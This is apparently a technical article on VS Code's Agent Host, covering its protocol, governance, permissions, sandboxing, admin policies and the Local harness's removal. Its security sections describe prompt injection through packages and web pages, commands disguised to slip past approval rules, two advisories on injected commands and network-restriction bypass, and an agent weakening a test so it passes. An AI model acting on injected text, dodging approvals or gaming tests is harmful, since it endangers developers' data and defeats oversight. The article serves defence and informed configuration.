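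Another change affected saved annotations, which used to record only the turn they belonged to and now also record the session and chat. The first version of VS Code's update treated older annotations as invalid and discarded them. The team noticed this during review and added code to convert them.

Microsoft also removed the field that recorded the purpose of each question the user is asked. VS Code still needs that information and now stores it in the optional `_meta` field. Other companies' clients can read it there, but AHP no longer defines what it means.

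These were mostly sensible corrections, and it was better to make them before promising compatibility. But Microsoft could update its own host and clients in one commit, while outside developers had to find and make each change themselves. More such work is likely, since Microsoft calls further incompatible changes "inevitable". It contrasts AHP with the Language Server Protocol, its earlier standard for connecting editors to programming-language tools, which has largely kept its compatibility. Five days after VS Code adopted 1.0.0, Lourens and colleagues wrote that the AHP specification was still under active development.

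### Who decides what changes

Microsoft owns AHP's repository and controls the releases. Lourens and colleagues invite outsiders to share feedback there, but they do not describe a formal process for proposing changes or give other companies a vote.

ACP is developed more openly. Its developers discuss written proposals called RFDs and had completed more than 15 between version 1 and the July draft. Since February, Brandt has shared the role of lead maintainer with Sergey Ignatov of JetBrains, so no single company holds both posts. Zed and JetBrains still have most of the influence, but agent makers can at least follow how a proposal becomes part of the protocol.

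Because AHP is under the MIT license, other companies could copy the protocol and develop their own version if Microsoft made a change they disliked. But VS Code would presumably keep using Microsoft's version, and few companies would want a protocol that did not work with VS Code.

### Hosts and clients from outside Microsoft

In June, Microsoft's *Implementations* listed only one AHP server, VS Code's own host. At least one outside project has since built all or most of another. Pkg Stats' *@wyrd-company/ahp-server* describes a TypeScript library from Wyrd Company, with separate adapters for Codex, Claude, Cursor and an agent called Pi. The library can save sessions to disk and accept several clients at once, and its developers test it against Microsoft's TypeScript client.

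It is a library, so a programmer still has to write the program that runs it. After a lost connection, it sends a snapshot instead of replaying missed messages, as AHP permits. It lacks a few of the protocol's commands and has no security features for remote use or for several customers sharing one server. It also uses action names, such as `session/delta`, that date from before chats had their own channels. A client on AHP 1.0.0 could work with it only by also supporting that older version of the protocol. Pkg Stats lists 352 downloads, so few people are likely to depend on it.

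The same publisher also made a client. Pkg Stats' *@wyrd-company/a2a-ahp* describes an adapter that makes an AHP host available through Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. An outside agent could give work to the host's agents without supporting AHP itself.

Grackle, an open-source program for running agents on several machines, also uses parts of AHP. According to Pkg Stats' *@grackle-ai/ahp*, Grackle copies Microsoft's message types and reducers from one fixed commit, so a change at Microsoft cannot break Grackle until its developer chooses to update. It runs Microsoft's test cases to check that the copied reducers behave correctly. DepScope's *@grackle-ai/ahp* lists 1,246 downloads a week, against about 20,000 for Microsoft's TypeScript library. Automated builds can inflate both figures because they may download a package on every run.

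Grackle is still small and experimental. In June it had 19 GitHub stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nick-pape/grackle* (2026), and its developer advised against using it in production. It is interesting mainly because it can already run ACP agents such as Goose. If it also lets clients connect through AHP, it will match the arrangement Microsoft proposed, with AHP above the host and ACP below. Its June README mentions the ACP agents but not AHP, so it is unclear how far the AHP work has got.

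## What limits an agent's actions: approvals, isolation and administrators' controls

Running an agent in its own process shields it from busy extensions but does little to limit what it can do to the computer. Commands and file edits still happen in the environment that contains the host, according to VS Code's architecture page. So when an agent runs `npm test` on a developer's laptop, the command normally has the developer's own access to files, saved logins and the network.

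The model may make a mistake, or someone may trick it. A web page, a file in the repository or the output of a tool can contain text meant to redirect the agent, which is called *prompt injection*. In the test-fix example, a downloaded package might contain a comment with instructions to upload the project's passwords.

VS Code has two layers of protection, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Approvals determine whether an action needs the developer's consent, and a sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach. VS Code also disables agents in any folder the developer has not marked as trusted.

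### When the agent has to ask

By default, a Copilot session runs common read-only commands automatically and asks before risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. The developer can allow a command once, for the rest of the session or permanently. Session and permanent approvals can cover either the exact command or a prefix. For example, approving the prefix `npm run build` also approves that command with other arguments.

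Approving a command prefix can allow more than the developer expects. GitHub warns that in Copilot CLI, approving `rm ./this-file.txt` for the session also approves every other `rm` command, including one that deletes everything in the folder.

Session approvals also last longer than before because sessions themselves last longer. They remain after the window is closed and can still apply when the developer resumes the session days later. Permanent approvals belong to one Agent Host. On the developer's own machine, they stay in sync with the user's settings, but a remote host keeps its own list, so removing an approval locally does not remove it from the remote host.

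Developers can also write rules for terminal commands:

```json
{
  "chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove": {
    "/^npm test$/": true,
    "rm": false
  }
}
```

If the agent requests `npm test && rm -rf build`, VS Code checks the two commands separately. The first matches a `true` rule and the second matches a `false` rule, so VS Code asks the developer for approval. A `false` rule requires approval but never blocks a command.

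In Copilot sessions, the prompt may not appear. The Copilot runtime can approve a command before checking these rules if it classifies the command as read-only or runs it in the sandbox. VS Code can also misread a command, partly because it analyzes zsh and fish commands as if they were bash, and an attacker can disguise a command so that no rule matches. Microsoft calls automatic terminal approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

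The Local harness can request approval twice when fetching a web page, once before it contacts the site and again before it gives the page to the model. Copilot requests only the first approval, so developers who move from Local lose a chance to spot injected instructions before the page reaches the model.

Removing a tool is another way to limit an agent, separate from approving the tool's actions. But according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, developers cannot change the list of tools built into the Copilot harness.

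### From Manual permissions to Autopilot

Each harness has its own settings for how often the agent asks:

| Harness | Most prompts | In between | Fewest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Manual permissions | Assisted permissions | Allow all |
| Claude | Request approval | Edit automatically | A setting that skips every permission check |
| Codex | Default Permissions | Auto-Review | Full Access |

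The columns are only roughly equivalent. Codex's Default Permissions, for instance, let the agent edit the project and run routine commands without asking, but not use the internet or files outside the project. Auto-Review keeps the same limits and sends requests for more access to an automatic reviewer. Claude also has a Plan mode, in which the agent outlines its approach before changing anything.

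The names of the levels have changed since spring, when GitHub (2026) listed them as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In the Copilot harness, Autopilot is now a mode in which the agent keeps working until it decides the task is complete. Autopilot retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise stop the work. If the agent in the example can't tell whether the test or the code is wrong, it may choose for itself in this mode, and it could weaken the test to make it pass.

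Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Autopilot also turns off approval prompts. The permissions guide states that Autopilot approves every tool call, as Allow all does. *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says Autopilot controls whether work continues, separately from the permission level. It is safer to assume that an agent on Autopilot will not ask for approval.

Techzine reported that version 1.124 made Autopilot available to all users by default in June. The release also included an optional variant of Autopilot in which a second, smaller model checks the conversation to determine whether the task is finished. This variant ran for no more than three rounds, which limits the cost if the second model keeps classifying the task as unfinished.

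### A model that judges each tool call

On 22 July, a week after the Agent Host's introduction, version 1.130 added *assisted permissions* for agents on the host. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.130* (2026), a language model assesses the risk of each tool call to determine whether it runs automatically or needs the developer's approval. For example, it would probably allow `npm test` but require approval for a command that sends a configuration file to an unfamiliar address.

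Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes, but it does not appear to have published any error rates, such as how often the model approves a harmful call or interrupts the developer over a harmless one. Without the rate of harmful approvals, nobody outside Microsoft can judge how much risk a developer accepts by choosing this level.

Assisted permissions could still be safer than manual approval for some people. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes *approval fatigue*, where developers who confirm one command after another stop reading them carefully. They may read each prompt if they see only a few in an afternoon. However, injected text that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge, if the judge reads it too.

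### Worktrees, containers and the terminal sandbox

In the Agents window, the developer can give a session its own worktree by selecting the New Worktree checkbox. Version 1.130 extended this option from Copilot to Claude and Codex. A worktree keeps the agent's edits separate, but it does not stop a command from using the network or changing files elsewhere on the computer.

Copilot sessions in a worktree always use Allow all, so a developer might choose a worktree to be careful and end up with an agent that never asks for permission. Turning on the sandbox as well would be sensible.

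A Dev Container gives the agent a separate environment, but how separate depends on its configuration. If the container includes a folder from the laptop, commands in the container may be able to change that folder.

The terminal sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a command and any programs the command starts. It stays on under Allow all and Autopilot. By default, it leaves outbound network access open, so the developer has to restrict that separately. In a Copilot session, the command `/sandbox policy` shows the restrictions in effect.

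Suppose one of the project's packages contains a malicious script that runs with the tests:

| Protection | Changing files outside the project | Reading the developer's SSH keys | Sending the code to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worktree alone | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Dev Container | Possible for files the container can reach | Possible if the container can reach them | Possible unless its network settings prevent it |
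| Sandbox with default network access | Blocked except in allowed folders | Blocked unless someone has allowed it | Possible |
| Sandbox with the network blocked | Blocked except in allowed folders | Blocked unless someone has allowed it | Blocked |

The sandbox does not cover the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, which go through VS Code's permission checks instead. It also can't protect a password that the developer deliberately gives to a command. The settings and caches of other developer tools can weaken the sandbox.

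Sandboxing is in preview on macOS, Linux and WSL, and experimental on Windows. For Copilot CLI and the Copilot app, GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* lists Windows 11 version 25H2 among the requirements. If a computer can't enforce the restrictions, the Copilot app does not run the command, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. VS Code has its own settings for this situation, and a developer who relies on the sandbox should check that those settings don't let commands run outside it.

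### Two security flaws from August

On 11 August, Microsoft disclosed a flaw that let injected instructions run commands on the user's machine without a confirmation prompt. An attacker could have put the instructions in a web page, a repository file or a tool's response, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-70335 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026). The attacker did not need an account, but the user had to run the agent on that content. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10.

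The second flaw, which Microsoft disclosed the same day and rated 8.2, let an attacker bypass the agent's network restrictions. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-69306 Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as "failing open", which means a protection allows access when something goes wrong. Version 1.132.1 fixed both flaws, and Microsoft knew of no attacks using either.

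Neither advisory names the Agent Host, so it is unclear whether the flaws affected the new harnesses, the Local harness or both. There seems to be no public advisory about the host's remote connections, although the missing check of SSH servers' keys, which Lourens fixed that month, arguably deserved one.

### How one agent gives work to another

Version 1.129 added tools that let agents on the host manage other sessions. An agent can list the developer's sessions, read recent conversations in them, create new sessions or chats, and send messages to the ones it created. This lets it hand off unrelated work instead of adding it to the same conversation.

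Suppose the agent traces the failing test to a date function and notices that the project's documentation describes the function incorrectly. It first lists the existing sessions, with their status, folder and file changes. The list omits archived sessions unless the agent asks for them. One session, "Upgrade date library", is in progress, so the agent reads its recent messages and learns that that session's agent plans to replace the same function.

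The first agent can't message the other one about the overlap, because it did not create that session. It can tell the developer, who can decide which job should go first. For the documentation, it creates a new session and prepares a message: "Correct the description of the date function. Do not change the code." VS Code asks the developer to confirm the message before sending it, and shows an Open Session button for the new session. When the work is done, the first agent can read the result, but the developer must confirm again before it can send a correction.

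VS Code's July release notes describe two more safeguards. An agent can't message its own chat, which prevents it from running on its own instructions indefinitely. VS Code also caps bursts of messages so that one request can't start an unlimited number of sessions. Microsoft hasn't said what the cap is, so developers can't work out how many sessions one bad request could start or how much they could be billed for it.

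The confirmation is the most useful of these safeguards because it shows the developer what the second agent will receive. If the new session uses a worktree in the Copilot harness, the confirmation may be the last prompt the developer sees, since the second agent will run with Allow all.

It is less clear whether the first agent needs confirmation to send a message when it uses Allow all. In July, Microsoft wrote that sending a message "always" requires confirmation, but its current guide describes Allow all as running every tool call without confirmation. If Allow all now covers messages too, the cap is the main limit on how far an agent can spread its work.

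The July notes don't mention any confirmation before an agent reads a session. An agent that followed injected instructions could therefore read conversations about other projects. It would normally send whatever it read to its model provider, even if the company had approved that provider for only one of the projects.

### What administrators can enforce

A company may want to make these choices for its developers. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes three sets of controls. Enterprise-managed settings apply to Copilot across products such as VS Code and Copilot CLI. Device policies apply to VS Code on the company's computers, and GitHub's organization settings apply to the developer's account. If a managed setting and a device policy control the same thing, the managed setting takes precedence.

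An administrator could use these managed settings to remove Allow all and require approval before an agent pushes code to a shared repository:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "ask": ["Shell(/^git\\s+push\\b/)"]
  }
}
```

With these settings, VS Code would also disable the Claude and Codex harnesses by default because, unlike the Copilot runtime, they cannot enforce managed settings. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule about `git push` by choosing one of them. Claude models remain available inside the Copilot harness if the company allows them.

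The restriction is broader than it needs to be. Even an empty list of rules triggers it, and so does a managed setting that turns the sandbox off. A company that only wants to collect usage data could lose access to two harnesses.

Since version 1.147, administrators can make an exception by listing `claude`, `codex` or both in `vscode.allowedHarnesses`. They have to deliver this setting through a file or device-management software, because GitHub's server-based delivery does not support it yet. Listing a harness makes it available but does not apply Copilot's rules on permissions, sandboxing, MCP servers or plugins to it.

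Similarly, the Local harness does not enforce the sandbox and permission rules that depend on the Copilot runtime, or load *Policy Hooks*, a company's own hooks for checking or recording an agent's actions. Since version 1.143, VS Code has directed developers to Copilot when managed settings turn on the sandbox or forbid specific actions, unless an administrator uses a temporary migration setting. An `ask` rule like the one above does not trigger this redirection, so unless the administrator prohibited Local, developers could presumably still choose it, and the rule would have no effect there.

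Some device policies are weaker in Copilot than in Local. If an administrator marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, Local asks before every use. Copilot only removes the Allow all option for the session, so assisted permissions or a saved approval can still let the tool run. The `ChatAgentMode` policy leaves the Agent Host's harnesses available in the editor window, even though it appears to turn agents off.

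If an administrator turns on network filtering and lists the permitted domains, Copilot's web tool cannot reach any other domain, even with Allow all. A policy introduced in version 1.144 prevents developers from sharing their machines as GitHub environments, but it does not cover SSH or dev tunnels.

Policy Hooks are less dependable for blocking actions. If a hook takes too long to respond, the action goes ahead. The hooks also run outside the sandbox, so an administrator has to keep their scripts where an agent can't edit them. Because harnesses differ in so many ways, it is worth following Microsoft's advice to test the policy with a harmless action that it should block.

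### Who watched and who acted

After the July release, Futurum Group analyst Mitch Ashley argued that when several people can open the same session, a company's audit trail has to separate those who watched from those who acted. A bank, for instance, might need to know who approved a command that changed its payment software, and who could see the code at the time.

AHP provides part of this. Suppose the developer approves `git push` on a laptop while a teammate watches in a browser. The host sends the approval to both clients with the laptop's client ID and the reason `user-action`, so a log of these messages would show that someone approved the command and from which client. It would not show the teammate, because watching produces no action. To record that the teammate was watching, the host would have to log subscriptions itself.

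The log would not identify the developer either, because Microsoft's schema identifies only the client, using an ID that the client supplies. A developer who uses a laptop and a phone might appear under two IDs, and people who share a computer might appear under the same ID.

Signing in does not solve this. The access tokens that clients send are for services such as GitHub. According to Microsoft's *Authentication*, AHP keeps each connection's sign-in status out of the shared state. A host could match each connection to an account and record the name, but the June specification did not require it to, and some agents need no sign-in.

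Automatic approvals are also hard to trace. The field that records why a tool ran has three possible reasons, which Microsoft defined before it added assisted permissions. They include a saved setting but not a language model's judgment. Unless Microsoft has since added a fourth, an auditor could not tell from this field whether a fixed rule or a model had allowed the command.

Access control is a weak substitute for an audit trail here, because a client that connects through a GitHub environment gets what Microsoft calls "trusted-owner access" to the machine's sessions, tools and project files. A teammate who connects just to watch the test fix could therefore also approve commands and open other sessions on the same machine.

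Companies can collect more information through *telemetry*, the activity data that the Agent Host can send to a company's monitoring system. Since version 1.143, the Copilot harness can also save this data to a file. VS Code leaves out users' identities unless an administrator chooses to include them. Microsoft advises against treating a custom hook as a complete audit trail.

For now, a company that needs to know who did what should give each person a separate account on the remote machine and keep the connection logs. It could then match those logs to the client IDs in the host's actions. To identify people who only watched, it would also need a record of which sessions each client opened.

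## From opt-in setting to default: the rollout and the end of the Local harness

Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027, about seven months after it first offered the Agent Host as an option on developers' own machines. The Local harness does not enforce all of a company's rules.

### The rollout, version by version

According to a June summary from GitHub (2026), the host first appeared in preview on remote machines, in the same month that the Agents window entered preview in Stable, the standard version of VS Code.

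| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | 1.121 | Preview of remote hosts |
| 29 May | | First release of the TypeScript library for AHP |
| 15 July | 1.129 | Agent Host available as an opt-in setting |
| 22 July | 1.130 | Worktrees for Claude and Codex as well as Copilot |
| By 26 August | | Agent Host enabled in Stable |
| 14 October | 1.142 | Temporary setting for companies that need to keep Local as the default |
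| 21 October | 1.143 | Copilot harness becomes the default for new sessions |
| 11 November | 1.146 | Microsoft deprecates Local and stops developing it |
| February 2027 | | Planned removal of Local |

Version 1.129 moved agents out of the editor window, though some accounts date the change to version 1.133. Help Net Security described the dedicated process on 16 July, almost four weeks before 1.133 came out. The confusion may have arisen because Microsoft had introduced the host earlier but was still turning it on for everyone when 1.133 appeared.

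Developers could keep working in Local even after the host was turned on, and many probably did until October, when new sessions began to open in the Copilot harness.

On 4 November, in release notes that Releasebot reposted, Microsoft asked users to report any workflow or integration that kept their organization on Local. A week later it announced Local's removal. A large company could hardly have tested its workflows and replied in a week, although it still had three months to move off Local.

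According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.146*, Local remains usable during those months but is "functionally frozen". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *VS Code schaltet Local Harness im Februar ab* that Microsoft has not named a day or a version for the removal. Microsoft's guide to harnesses uses both "in February" and "by February", so it would be sensible to finish moving in January. The plan had not changed by 2 December, when a banner on the page for version 1.149 gave the same month.

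On 18 November, Brigit Murtaugh, one of the engineers who announced the Agent Host, published *The Copilot harness: Building on a shared foundation*. Microsoft introduced it as an explanation of the move, "guided by data and user feedback".

### How to keep Local until February

A developer whose editor is not under company management can keep Local in the menu with three experimental settings:

```json
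{
  "chat.editor.localAgent.enabled": true,
  "chat.defaultToCopilotHarness": false,
  "chat.editor.preferCopilotHarness": false
}
```

The first setting makes Local visible, and the other two stop VS Code from preferring Copilot. Local works only in the editor's Chat view, so these settings do not add it to the Agents window.

Administrators have two temporary settings of their own, which VS Code documents in the same guide:

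| Setting | Since | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `vscode.temporaryDefaultToLocalHarness: true` | 1.142 | Keeps Local available and stops VS Code from moving developers to Copilot automatically |
| `vscode.temporaryAllowLocalHarness: false` | 1.143 | Prohibits Local, Claude and Codex |

The 1.142 setting changes the default harness, but developers who have already chosen another one keep it. The setting also turns off the automatic move to Copilot that a company's sandbox and permission rules would otherwise trigger. If a company requires the sandbox, its developers could therefore end up working in a harness that does not enforce it. Microsoft tells administrators to review the security impact before using the setting.

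The 1.143 setting is for companies that want to stop using Local early. Its name is misleading, because it also blocks Claude and Codex. It takes precedence over `vscode.allowedHarnesses`, the exception that Microsoft added in version 1.147, so listing Claude and Codex there does not unblock them. A company that wants to offer Claude but not Local needs another way to keep developers off Local until February.

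Microsoft will remove the 1.142 setting together with Local, so it cannot extend the deadline.

### What happens to a team's customizations

Teams often teach an agent their own commands and rules, and many of those files need changes. The `Chat: Open Customizations` command now opens a page with a Migrations section that converts some of them. Cornelißen lists what the conversion covers:

| Customization | In the Copilot harness | What the team may have to redo |
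|---|---|---|
| Prompt file (`.prompt.md`) | Becomes a skill | Its choice of agent, model and tools |
| Custom agent | Goes in `.github/agents` for a team or `~/.copilot/agents` for one person | References to tools with new names |
| Tool set (`.toolsets.jsonc`) | A `tools` list in a custom agent replaces it | The list |
| Hook | Has no automatic conversion | The whole hook |
| MCP server | Can move | Prompts for input, and secrets saved in the editor |

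The loss from prompt files is easy to miss. Suppose the team in the test-fix example has a command, `/explain-failure`, with this simplified prompt file:

```markdown
---
agent: agent
model: gpt-6-luna
tools: ["search"]
---
Explain why the test fails. Do not change any files.
```

The conversion keeps the last line and drops the three settings above it. The command would presumably run on whichever model the developer had selected, and the agent could use its editing tools. "Do not change any files" would still be in the skill, but only as an instruction that the model might not follow.

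A team that used the list as a restriction could move it to a custom agent. The team should then check that the agent cannot edit files, because developers have less control over Copilot's built-in tools than they had in Local.

In Local, agents handed work to a helper with a tool called `runSubagent`, which Copilot calls `task`. A custom agent whose instructions still use the old name may do the work itself or report that the tool is missing.

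Hooks take more work because someone has to rewrite and test them. Copilot's support for hooks was also incomplete at first. Version 1.145 included a fix from an outside contributor, Yehuda Katz, that made Copilot sessions recognize `userPromptTransformed` plugin hooks.

The usual problem with MCP servers will be a saved password. If the developer entered a database password for the server that looks up past test failures and VS Code saved it, the developer has to supply it again in a form that the Copilot harness accepts.

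The converted files are copies, and VS Code does not sync them with the originals. If half the team moves in December while the rest stay on Local, someone may correct the prompt file and leave the skill out of date. Cornelißen passes on Microsoft's advice to back up the files and try the change on a pilot project first. Moving everyone who shares a repository at the same time would also help.

Microsoft's *Customize agents for your workflow* calls prompt files "legacy" and recommends skills for all new work. A team that converts its prompt files to skills should be able to use the same set in VS Code, Copilot CLI and the Copilot app.

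### Tools that Copilot lacks and Local has lost

Some built-in and extension tools are missing from Copilot sessions, so a developer who depends on one should try it there well before February. Microsoft asks for reports of missing tools.

Staying on Local does not avoid the problem entirely, because Microsoft has been removing tools there too. Version 1.145, a week before the deprecation, took away three:

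- `#installExtension` let the agent install extensions. The agent now adds the ones a new project needs to a file, `.vscode/extensions.json`, and the developer installs them.
- `#runCommand` let the agent run the editor's own commands. When chat diagnoses a network fault, for instance, it now asks the developer to run the diagnostic command and share the report.
- `#newWorkspace`, with the `/new` command, created a project from a template. The developer now opens an empty folder and describes the project to the agent.

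The first two changes let the developer check the agent's proposed actions. But because of them, a team that has not started to migrate must edit custom agents and prompt files that mention the old tools, then convert the same files a few weeks later.

### Moving old conversations

One of the three ways to move an existing conversation to Copilot is the handoff described earlier, in which the developer chooses Copilot from a Local session's harness menu.

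If company policy requires Copilot, opening an old Local conversation can start the move automatically. Where the host supports it, VS Code imports the history and any unsent message into a new session without submitting anything to the model. The original stays in the archive and is read-only.

Where the host does not support importing, the developer can select Continue in Copilot, which starts a new conversation with the old transcript attached. The model can read the old turns, but only as reference material, so the developer presumably cannot return to the fourth turn of the test fix and fork the conversation there. A long transcript may also fill much of the model's context window.

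An archived conversation does not move automatically, so it is worth looking through the archive before February for anything still useful.

### Developers with their own keys or local models

The change is easiest for people who get their models through Copilot. They keep their subscription, including the free one. According to Cornelißen, GitHub stresses that the switch moves no files to the cloud. The agent still runs on the developer's own machine.

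The removal of Local will have a greater effect on people who use their own API key or run a model on their own computer with a program such as Ollama. Local has stable support for both, but the Copilot harness's support is experimental. Unless Microsoft finishes that support by February, these developers will have only an experimental option.

This is awkward for Microsoft because it was promoting such uses in the spring. GitHub announced in its June summary that developers could now use their own models in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to the internet. Cornelißen couldn't find anything in the documentation about whether the Copilot harness will work there without a GitHub sign-in. Organizations with air-gapped networks usually have strict rules about experimental software, so an experimental replacement may not be enough.

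@IT's *VS Codeの新規セッションで「ハーネス」がデフォルトに 複数AIモデルを競わせる新機能も* reports that version 1.143 added the option to run a model on the developer's own machine in a Copilot session. The model is Microsoft's small MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and it uses no Copilot credits. But this feature is also experimental, and it needs a GitHub sign-in and an NVIDIA graphics processor with at least 96 GB of memory, which very few developers who run Ollama on a laptop have.

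Cornelißen suggests three alternatives that support both personal keys and local models: Zed, JetBrains AI Assistant, and the Cline extension. Cline is the smallest change because it has its own agent and works inside VS Code. Like other extensions, though, it would probably stop when the window closes, so users would keep their models but lose the main benefit of the Agent Host.

### What users objected to

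In issue 347616 in VS Code's public repository, users asked Microsoft to keep Local as an optional extension. According to Cornelißen, they missed reviewing changes file by file and working on projects with several repositories. They found Copilot slower, and they wanted stable support for their own keys and local models before Local disappeared. The VS Code team replied that the feedback would go into the Copilot harness but did not respond to the request to keep Local.

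Microsoft had already started to address the first complaint. After feedback that edits in Copilot sessions were hard to accept or reject, version 1.143 introduced an experimental *working set*, a list of changed files above the message box. Selecting Keep on a file removes it from the list, and the file returns if the agent edits it again.

The first version of the working set had no button for undoing a file's changes. By version 1.145 it had one, and it was on by default in the editor window. Microsoft also fixed how it opened files on remote machines and how it tracked several simultaneous edits to one file. Two weeks later, some people in the issue were still dissatisfied. The working set was new and still experimental, and it may not track every edit.

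The requested optional extension would require Microsoft to keep adapting the old harness to new models, which is much of the work that a shared harness saves. An unmaintained extension would avoid that work but would get worse with each new model. Delaying the removal until personal keys and local models are stable in Copilot would address the most serious complaint with less work, and Microsoft has given no public reason why the removal cannot move from February.

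### Defects that appeared during the rollout

Other problems came from how the new parts interacted. If a company turned off Claude or Codex, a developer who had used that agent before could find that a new chat was read-only, because VS Code had saved their choice of harness. Since version 1.145, a new chat falls back to the default harness and keeps any unsent message.

Developers who start several sessions a day can fill a disk with worktrees. Version 1.143 added an experimental command, `Chat: Open Worktree Cleanup`, which shows how much space unused worktrees take and deletes those the developer selects. It skips sessions that are active, pinned or waiting for input. If the developer later restores a session, VS Code can recreate its worktree. Version 1.148 extended the cleanup to remote hosts, according to IT之家.

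Until version 1.143, developers also could not see the output of some commands that a Copilot agent left running in the background, such as a long test run. Version 1.145 included a setting from another outside contributor, Spencer Schoenberg, that stops the Agent Host from naming Copilot as a co-author in Git commits.

Weekly releases let Microsoft fix most of these problems within weeks. They also meant that a company testing the Copilot harness in November saw it change every Wednesday.

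### Whether the new harness is faster

The users who called Copilot slower may have been right, but the available speed figures are not enough to tell. The most precise figure is for opening old chats. Before version 1.143, a very long chat could freeze the window for up to about 30 seconds while VS Code restored its history. Microsoft tested a chat with about 1,150 requests and 530 MB of history, opening it for the first time after the window started, and @IT reported that the longest freeze fell from 28.3 seconds to 0.6.

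That is a large improvement for anyone with such a chat, but few chats are that long. The figures are medians of three runs on macOS, measured on the same chat before and after one repair to VS Code. They don't measure how quickly Copilot fixes a test compared with Local.

Version 1.145 made long Copilot chats smoother to reopen and scroll through, and version 1.148 shortened the wait before the Agent Host begins to reply. IT之家 did not say by how much, but the improvement suggests that the delay was noticeable, which fits the complaint. Version 1.149 measurably improved scrolling and syntax highlighting in the editor, but these changes do not affect the agents.

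### Whether it solves more tasks

A test from Visual Studio, Microsoft's other development environment, addresses the question more directly. On 10 November, Abo Sheasha (2026) announced in *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade* that Copilot Chat there had moved to the Copilot SDK with version 18.12. Microsoft gave the old and new engines the same 157 tasks and the same model. The old engine solved 103 tasks (66%) and the new one solved 124 (79%), according to Endicott in *Microsoft wants developers spending less time fixing AI mistakes*.

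Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Both engines attempted the same tasks, so the comparison depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other did not. The new engine failed 33 tasks. In the worst case for Microsoft's claim, the old engine solved all 33, so the new engine alone solved 54. If the two were equally good, either engine would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 87 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 33 would happen about 3% of the time. Any other overlap between the two engines would make chance an even less likely explanation.

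This calculation assumes that Microsoft ran one comparison and published it. Endicott writes that the new engine solved "up to" 21 more tasks, which may mean that 21 was the best of several results and the typical gain was smaller.

The result also has limited bearing on VS Code. The old engine in Visual Studio was not the Local harness, and the tasks came from C# projects, such as Windows desktop apps and services for Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had been tuning Local for VS Code for a long time, so replacing it could bring a smaller gain or none. Still, the test makes it plausible that a harness alone can change how many tasks a model completes.

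In *Evaluating performance and efficiency of the GitHub Copilot agentic harness across models and tasks*, GitHub compared its Copilot CLI harness with Claude Code, using two Claude models, and with OpenAI's Codex CLI, using two GPT models, on five sets of tasks. Copilot completed about as many tasks as its rivals and mostly used fewer *tokens*, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure and bill a model's work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, where Copilot's token efficiency with the two GPT models was 7% and 4% worse.

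These results are useful to someone choosing between Copilot and Claude, but less so to someone who has to leave Local, because the comparison did not include it. Counts of solved tasks and tokens also don't measure whether one shared process uses less memory than a runtime in every window, or how often that process crashes.

A direct test would run Local and Copilot on the same tasks in VS Code with the same model, several times each, and record time, memory and failures along with the results. A team can do a small version with a dozen bugs it has already fixed, if it starts before February, while the current editor still includes both harnesses.
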